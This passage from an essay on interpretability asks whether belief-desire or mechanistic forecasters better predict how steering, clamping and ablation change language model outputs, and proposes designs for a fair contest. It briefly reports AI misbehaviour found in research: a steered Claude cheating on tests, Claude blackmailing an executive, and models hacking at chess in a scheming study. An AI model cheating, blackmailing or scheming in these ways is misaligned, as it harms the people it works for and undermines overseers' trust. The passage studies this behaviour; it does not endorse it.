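The limit is harder to predict. All 29 of Anthropic's features shared a safe range, from −5 to 5 on the researchers' scale, beyond which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell sharply. From this, the researchers could reasonably have predicted the same range for a thirtieth feature. But the rule might not apply to another model. In two of Fan and colleagues' models, vectors taken from a trained probe had to be about 20 times as strong as vectors made from averages. In the third model, the probe vectors needed less than a twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two.

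### Why removing a component may change little

Removing a component that contributes to an answer often hardly worsens the answer, though we might expect it to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern across models of various sizes and families, though the compensation was usually incomplete.

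*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model that researchers understand unusually well. In a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. The model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than its score for "John", and removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing them individually.

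This defeats the simple forecast that removing a part also removes its contribution. Studying the intact model more closely may not help. Gong and colleagues prove that activations, the output's sensitivity to a component and the effect of removing it alone can, even together, fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method for finding backups requires the ablation whose effects we wanted to forecast. It removes the three main heads, then looks for components whose own removal now matters more. It ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

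In this example, a forecaster who took the intentional stance and ignored the ablation would have predicted the output correctly. She would have assumed that the model knew who got the drink and expected it to keep answering "Mary", without considering the eight backup heads.

Self-repair may be more regular than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups are not dormant at all. They are counterweights, which oppose the main signal in the intact model and stop opposing it when the signal goes. To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true, pairing each statement with one of the opposite truth value that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is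 the value for the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. They propose that the support a later component r gives to the correct verdict follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For a counterweight, γ is negative. If "own" is 1 and γ is −2, the component's support is −1 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. Its support rises to 1 when the main signal is neutral and to 3 when the signal is reversed. An observer who saw only the intact and reversed cases might think that an inactive helper had become active.

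Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope. They fitted lines to the results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results halfway between those values. The predictions accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The weights also partly indicated the strength of the coupling before any intervention. This is the best evidence that someone might eventually forecast the effects of ablation from a model's internals, but the test points lay between values they had already measured, and another smooth curve might have fitted too.

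The lines also stop predicting the response once the signal is pushed past a full reversal, where the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim their law only within the natural range of the activations. Defenders of the intentional stance restrict it to normal conditions in much the same way, and a critic who accepts the restriction on the law should accept this one too. Setting a neuron to zero may take it outside its natural range, because zero may fall at a different point on the scale for each prompt.

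### Who gets the credit for a label

If Anthropic had announced only that it would hold feature 31,164,353 at ten times its maximum activation, nobody could have predicted that the effect would involve bridges. The prediction would have been easy for anyone told that this was the Golden Gate Bridge feature. That label describes the feature by its meaning, so a prediction based on it is not purely mechanistic, and a defender of the intentional stance may feel that her opponent is using her vocabulary.

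The mechanist can answer that researchers arrived at the label by studying the model's internals. Talking with Claude would not have shown them which of 34 million directions concerned the bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen add that steering also checks the label. If turning up a feature produces the topic on its label, the label is unlikely to be an accident of the texts that researchers examined.

I think this answer earns the mechanist credit for connecting the intervention with a topic. Predicting advice about spending $10 from that topic also takes ordinary knowledge, such as that the bridge has a toll. But, as with the feature for errors in code, the intentional stance deserves credit for the rest only where beliefs or desires predict something that the topic alone does not. This happened when a little added desperation led Claude to cheat on tests without sounding desperate.

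Critics also question how accurately the labels describe the features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the texts that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature are unrelated to the bridge. The critic says the name fits only very strong activations, estimated from Anthropic's graph to be fewer than 10% of the total, and compares it to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues accept that the labels fit weak activations less well, but in effect reply that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model's behavior.

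How well a feature's label predicts the effect of an intervention depends on the intervention. Clamping a feature far above its maximum puts it in or beyond the range where its label fits best, so the label is a reasonable guide to the topic of the output. Ablating the feature also removes its weak activations, which the model may use for something the label doesn't cover. A reader of the same critique makes this point about the feature for errors in code: if its weak activations serve other purposes, removing it should also damage other abilities, which someone forecasting from the label would not expect.

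Even Ong and colleagues' forecasts depend on labels, since they trained their probes on a judge's ratings of qualities such as thoroughness. Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio comes closer to a purely mechanistic forecast, because once someone has sorted the texts into two groups, the calculation doesn't use what the groups mean. But for the same reason, we can use it to predict only that a vector is likely to have a strong effect. Someone who relied on it alone could not have predicted that Claude would recommend a drive across the bridge.

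## What a fair comparison would require

If only the belief-desire forecasters or only the mechanistic forecasters get a feature's label, comparing their predictions will mostly measure how much the label helps. Psychologists who compare species have long had to deal with similarly unequal tests.

Babies who drop their favorite toys may understand gravity and just have poor control of their hands, as Firestone points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). In experiments, infants stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.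 Since the test no longer required speech, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack a capacity for language.

The forecaster who expected Claude to suggest lunch is in the same position as the babies. Her prediction was wrong, but nobody had told her about the clamp. We would learn more if she had known about it and still got the answer wrong.

A comparison can be fair even if its conditions differ. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton (2021), in *Replications, Comparisons, Sampling and the Problem of Representativeness in Animal Cognition Research*, consider a researcher who wants to know whether dolphins and elephants react differently to familiar people and strangers. She should test the dolphins in water and the elephants on land. Similarly, each forecaster should have what their method requires. A mechanistic forecaster needs the model's weights, and a belief-desire forecaster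 needs to have talked with the model.

The losing side can always suspect some further unfairness. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reports that the psychologist M. E. Bitterman raised this worry in 1965 about fish that did badly on a learning task. They may have been less hungry than the other animals, or liked the reward less, and he asked whether anyone could ever rule out every such difference. The usual remedy is to change one suspected factor at a time and see whether the difference in performance persists, which *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* calls systematic variation. For steering, the main suspected factor is information, so researchers should give the label to half of the forecasters on each side.

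### What each side knows

Unequal information has already made some comparisons between people and language models unfair. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses a finding that people were better than models at matching verbs with distant subjects. The people had received context that the models had not, which may have made the task easier for them.

In a steering test, both sides should get the same description of the intervention, including the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the layer, the steering strength, and the tokens on which the researchers will steer. "The bridge is constantly on the model's mind" isn't a neutral description, because its author has already worked out which mental state the steering produces, and everyday psychology usually can't do that unaided. Researchers could still give both sides this sentence in a separate part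 of the test, to see how well each can reason from it. In either case, whoever writes the description must not have seen any steered answers.

Research on explanations of AI models offers some ready-made designs. It often measures simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's answers with the help of an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's answers with explanations and a further model to do so without them. The value of the explanations is the difference in accuracy:

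$$\text{Sim} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}$$

Each type of explanation gets its own predictor, and all the predictors receive the same amount of text. For steering, matching the amount of text would not be enough, because the words "Golden Gate Bridge" are far more useful to a predictor than several thousand numbers from a vector.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase experiment to test whether people and language models predict better after seeing an explanation. Researchers could do the same with a feature's label by asking for a forecast, revealing the label, and asking again. But simulatability research has mostly concerned changes to a model's input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, which means predicting the answer to a given input, from counterfactual simulation,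 which means predicting the answer after someone alters that input. In a steering test, forecasters would predict what happens when someone alters the activations but keeps the input the same.

Language models could also act as the forecasters, which would make it easy to collect thousands of predictions. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such forecasters can bypass the explanation they are supposed to use. They would hardly need one for the Golden Gate feature, since their training data probably includes accounts of Anthropic's demonstration, so the test should use interventions that nobody has written about. It would also help to give some forecasters the wrong label. If they predict at least as well as forecasters with the right one, neither group is using the label.

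A forecaster who gets only the raw vector might still turn it into something like a label in a few seconds by asking another language model about it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, including the vectors of autoencoder features. The rules should specify which tools forecasters can use, and let both sides use them.

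A fair comparison should also use real forecasters on both sides. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, a bias in which people score a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. A critic of the intentional stance could make a similar mistake by comparing an actual belief-desire forecaster with an imaginary engineer who can predict everything from the weights. Ong and colleagues' results show that actual engineers sometimes struggle to predict whether a side effect will go up or down.

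### What they predict and when

The outcome to be predicted should be described in terms that leave little room for dispute, such as "the reply contains the name of the bridge". If it is described as "the model becomes obsessed with the bridge", the two sides may agree about every word the model writes and still disagree about who was right.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) gives an example of a loaded outcome from research on whether AI models scheme against their users. In a study of models that cheat at chess, the researchers defined hacks to include some moves that were merely unexpected, because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly. Anyone predicting "hacks" in that study would have been predicting the researchers' interpretation as well as the model's moves.

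Simple outcomes are also easier to judge reliably. When three people sorted 600 of Fan and colleagues' steered answers into the study's three categories, their agreement with the labels a model had given was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ong and colleagues used finer judgments, having a model score qualities such as initiative from 1 to 4. A second model largely agreed with the first, at a rank correlation of 0.93. But blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of 15 behaviors, so the agreement between the models doesn't establish that either judged well.

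The choice of outcomes to predict can favor one side even when the questions are worded neutrally. A mechanistic forecaster will probably do well if all the questions are about which words become more frequent, while a belief-desire forecaster would prefer questions about decisions. Each side should therefore choose half of the questions.

Forecasters have to record their predictions before anyone runs the steered model, because it is easy to explain a result in mental terms afterward. When more anger made Claude less likely to blackmail an executive, we could say that furious people ruin their own plans, but we could have explained the result equally well if the blackmail had kept increasing. Farrar and colleagues make the same complaint about animal research, where many theories are vague enough to fit nearly any result. Asking forecasters for a probability makes it harder to count every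 result as a success.

The rule also applies to mechanistic forecasts, some of which rely on a little steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) predicts how well 14 different directions will steer a model, using the angle between each one and a reference direction. Across six combinations of concept and model, the correlation between predictions and results ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The predictions also required one measurement of how well the reference direction steered the model, and measurements of the side effects at various strengths. This is a good way to save work, but in a contest a belief-desire forecaster should get to see the same measurements.

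The people who run the test should not know the forecasts either. Summerfield and colleagues describe how Herb Terrace, the psychologist who led the Nim project, reviewed recordings of Nim with his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him to make the right signs. A researcher who knows that a colleague has predicted bridges may likewise choose a prompt that easily brings up bridges.

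### Which interventions to test

To avoid relying on hand-picked examples, researchers should draw interventions at random from a large set and report every result. Anthropic chose the Golden Gate Bridge feature for its demonstration because it was striking. Ape researchers also had favorite examples, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but they did not work out how often such a combination would turn up by chance.

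Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, came close to this. He sampled 300 autoencoder features in each of four models, leaving out those that were almost never or almost always active. Using measurements from the unsteered model, such as how crowded the directions around a feature were, he predicted how consistent the effects of steering it would be and how much this would disturb other features. He then tested his predictions on features and texts that he had held back. In GPT-2 small, the features he expected to steer cleanly had more consistent effects and disturbed other features less. In Llama, they disturbed other features less but were not more consistent. In Pythia, another small model, they were more consistent but did not disturb other features less. Testing only one of these models would therefore have led to the wrong general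 rule.

Sampling features at random would make the test harder for anyone who relies on labels. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that some features respond strongly to a concept in the text, but steering with them has no visible effect on the output. Someone who has seen only famous examples will keep predicting effects that don't appear. The kind of concept also matters. Fan and colleagues found that steering succeeded 7% to 15% of the time for surface features of the text, such as emojis, and 13% to 30% of the time for broader behaviors, such as asking a clarifying question. They excluded cases where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, such as an academic tone in a summary of an academic paper, because a correct prediction there would deserve no credit.

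Researchers should test each intervention at several strengths, because the effect can change in kind as well as in size. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) gives the example of a feature labeled as mentions of tennis. A model completed the sentence "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the tennis feature at strength 1, it switched to soccer, later mentioned basketball, and never mentioned tennis. At strength 2, it discussed tennis and famous tennis players. A forecaster who predicted tennis would have been wrong at the lower strength and right at the higher one. Duan used a single strength for every feature, while Ong and colleagues used five, spread evenly over the range in which each vector left the text intact.

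Each test also needs random vectors of the same length as the real one. Without them, a forecaster might get credit for predicting a change that any disturbance would have caused. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points on the four-point scale, while the typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The small effect of random directions fits Dennett's view that the patterns we describe in terms of beliefs and desires can absorb random disturbances. But an average over many prompts might hide changes that cancel out.

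The comparison should also include simple rules of thumb. Nim once produced a sentence of 16 signs that consisted of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders. Summerfield and colleagues complain that most ape researchers never ruled out the simple explanation that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. For steering, one simple rule is to predict that words related to the label become more common and nothing else changes. Another is to predict only whether the answers get fuller or terser. This second rule might do well, because Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaboration and brevity, accounted for about 64% of the variance in their side effects. If a forecaster who attributes beliefs and desires can't beat these rules, she hasn't shown that the attributions help.

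Comparing the intervention with a prompt of similar content helps show whether the intervention caused a forecaster's failure. If the forecaster also fails when someone asks the model to keep the bridge in mind, the clamp isn't the cause. But a prompt that really matches is hard to find. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steering produced personality traits at least as well as prompting did, but was much worse at making a model imitate public figures. Steered answers also scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. Researchers could adjust the prompt until the prompted model mentions the bridge as often as the steered model does, then ask forecasters to predict everything else.

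Finally, forecasters should report how much work each prediction took. Dennett recommended the intentional stance largely because it takes so much less work than the alternatives, and a test that counted only accuracy would ignore that advantage. Measuring all the side effects in Ong and colleagues' study took about 128,000 steered answers per model, while their forecasts needed at most about 2,000 unsteered ones. A person who reads a label and thinks for a minute does much less work than either, but the work of training the autoencoder that produced the label should be counted for everyone who uses it.

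### Scoring the Golden Gate case

Suppose four forecasters each give a probability that Claude 3 Sonnet, with its bridge feature clamped, will mention the bridge when asked about something unrelated. A standard way to score them is log loss. If a forecaster gave the event a probability of p, her score is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if it happens} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

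Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain scores 0 if right and infinity if wrong, while someone who says 50% scores 0.69 either way. The probabilities below are invented, and the scores assume that Claude mentions the bridge.

| Forecaster | Probability (invented) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-desire, told nothing | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Belief-desire, told that the bridge is constantly on the model's mind | 0.90 | 0.11 |
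| Mechanistic, given the feature label | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mechanistic, given only the raw vector | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On these numbers, the scores depend much more on what the forecasters know than on how they reason. Information improves the belief-desire score by 3.8 and the mechanistic score by 2.9, while the two informed forecasters differ by only about 0.05. The two uninformed forecasters differ by about 0.9, but both were confident and wrong. The one with the vector might have hedged slightly more because he knew that someone had intervened. Comparing only the first and third forecasters in the table would hide the effect of information and make the mechanistic approach seem to have won by a huge margin.

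We also shouldn't draw any conclusion from the small difference between the informed forecasters, because it comes from a single reply. If the clamped model mentioned the bridge in 90% of its replies, the belief-desire forecaster would narrowly win over many replies, with an average score of 0.33 against 0.35 for the mechanistic forecaster.

Whether the model mentions the bridge is too easy to predict to distinguish predictions based on beliefs from those based on activations. Anyone who knows that the intervention concerns the bridge will expect the model to mention it, whatever they think about beliefs or activations. It is harder to predict that the model will say it is the bridge when asked about its physical form.

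A forecaster who thinks of the model as preoccupied would probably expect it to say that it is an AI that can't stop thinking about a bridge, since people with a fixation rarely believe they are its object. She might give a probability of 0.05 to the model saying that it is the bridge. A mechanistic forecaster might reason that the clamp pushes every description toward the bridge, including the model's description of itself, and say 0.30. These numbers are also invented. Since the altered Claude did say that it was the bridge, the forecasters would score 3.00 and 1.20. The gap of 1.8 is more than 30 times their gap on the easier event, and this time it comes from how they reasoned. But the label does not settle which forecaster gives the higher probability. A belief-desire forecaster could easily have argued that Claude has no body to contradict the idea, and given a higher probability than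 the mechanistic forecaster did.

If someone told her in advance that the model believed it was the bridge, she would do very well, but only because she had been given the answer. She would then need a harder event to predict, such as whether the model, after saying that it is the bridge, will still recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Someone who really thought he was a bridge would presumably find that an odd way to put it, but nothing would stop a model that merely drifts toward the topic from putting it that way.

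We can use the same scores to compare steering with a matched prompt. Let B be the average log loss of the belief-desire forecasters and M that of the mechanistic ones, and calculate

$$D = (B_{\text{steer}} - M_{\text{steer}}) - (B_{\text{prompt}} - M_{\text{prompt}})$$

Both sides forecast the same events, so differences in how hard those events are to predict cancel out. Suppose the belief-desire forecasters score 0.3 on prompts and 0.9 on steering, and the mechanistic ones score 0.4 and 0.6. Then D is (0.9 − 0.6) − (0.3 − 0.4) = 0.4. A positive D means that moving from prompts to steering worsens the belief-desire forecasts more than the mechanistic ones.

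### Supplying content, removing a capacity and disrupting processing

A single average over all interventions would hide much of what the three positions disagree about, because interventions have different kinds of effect. Clamping the bridge feature supplies content, ablating the attention heads that retrieve a name removes a capacity, and adding a random vector with a very large norm disrupts processing generally.

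When an intervention supplies content, defenders of the restricted stance expect an uninformed forecaster to fail but don't count that failure against the stance, and they make no prediction about an informed forecaster. Critics do count the failure, and those who take beliefs to be inner causes also expect a change to one belief to have the right consequences elsewhere. Those who hold the third position, that fairness depends on the intervention, expect an informed belief-desire forecaster to roughly match a mechanistic one with the same information and to beat the simple rule about related words, especially on decisions.

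Even here, "supplying" is a slightly misleading word. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a model that summed a series by adding the numbers one at a time. After brief steering at the start of its answer, it used the formula n(n+1)/2 instead. The researchers suggest that steering can move a model between methods that are already plausible for the prompt but can't create a method that isn't available. This might explain the trouble with imitating public figures, which requires knowledge as well as inclination. It also fits belief-desire reasoning, since a person can want to play the piano without being able to.

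When an intervention removes a capacity, defenders again excuse the forecaster for not foreseeing the loss. Critics expect a mechanistic forecaster to predict more precisely what will go wrong. The third position implies that a belief-desire forecaster can do well once she knows what is missing, if the missing capacity has an ordinary name. If she knows that a model can no longer retrieve names from earlier in a text, she can predict that it will guess or avoid using them. She will have much more trouble with a loss like that of the patient who could read "DIX" as a number but not as a syllable.

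When other components compensate for an ablated one, researchers should score the case separately, because a forecaster can get it right by ignoring the ablation. Many such cases would inflate the intentional stance's score for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs.

All three positions allow belief-desire forecasts to fail when an intervention disrupts processing, though critics would still count those failures against the stance. Nobody should expect to predict from a model's desires which token it will repeat forever. A mechanistic forecaster may predict the intervention strength at which the text becomes incoherent, but probably not the particular nonsense that follows. Dennett's defenders can't easily excuse a failure under small random vectors, however.

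Before they see the forecasts, researchers have to sort the interventions into those that supply content and those that disrupt processing. The category can depend on strength, since the same feature can supply content at ten times its maximum activation and disrupt processing at a hundred times. Researchers could steer the model on a separate set of prompts, which the forecasters never see, and count an intervention as disruptive if fewer than, say, 80% of the answers are coherent. Some cases will remain doubtful. When Templeton and colleagues turned down the feature for errors in code, they may have given the model the false belief that the code was fine or removed its ability to notice mistakes. Such cases should go into a separate group, so that nobody can reassign them later to suit a theory.

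### Results that would count against each position

The case for testing the intentional stance only under normal conditions would be weaker if failures under intervention predicted failures on ordinary text. Suppose researchers attribute beliefs and desires to 20 models and measure how badly the resulting forecasts do under modest interventions. They then use the same attributions to forecast how the models will respond, without intervention, to unfamiliar kinds of text. If the models that were hardest to predict under intervention are also the hardest to predict on new text, the earlier failures were a useful warning, even for someone who cares only about normal conditions. The researchers would have to compare models of similar ability, because weaker models might be harder to predict in both tests.

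The critics' case would be weaker if there were no such relationship. It would also be weaker if mechanistic forecasters with the same information did no better than belief-desire forecasters on the excluded interventions, because the restriction would then not be protecting the stance from any actual rival. If the mechanistic forecasters did better, the damage to the stance would depend on whether someone had claimed that beliefs are useful, that they give the best interpretation of the model's behavior, or that they are inner causes.

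The third position could fail in two ways. First, knowing whether an intervention supplies content, removes a capacity or disrupts processing might not help us predict where belief-desire forecasts succeed. The fairness of the test would then not depend on the intervention in the way the position's supporters think. Second, the forecasts might succeed when interventions supply content, but do no better than the rule about related words. That would suggest that the forecasters were predicting from the topic alone and that attributing beliefs didn't help.

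The two sides might also tie. Researchers who study animal minds often treat the simpler explanation as the default and give it up only when the evidence rules it out. But *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that neither the simpler explanation nor the mental one should automatically be the default. Anyone who wants a tie to count against attributing beliefs to a model therefore has to give a reason, for example that the mechanistic account has already predicted things that the belief-desire account could not.
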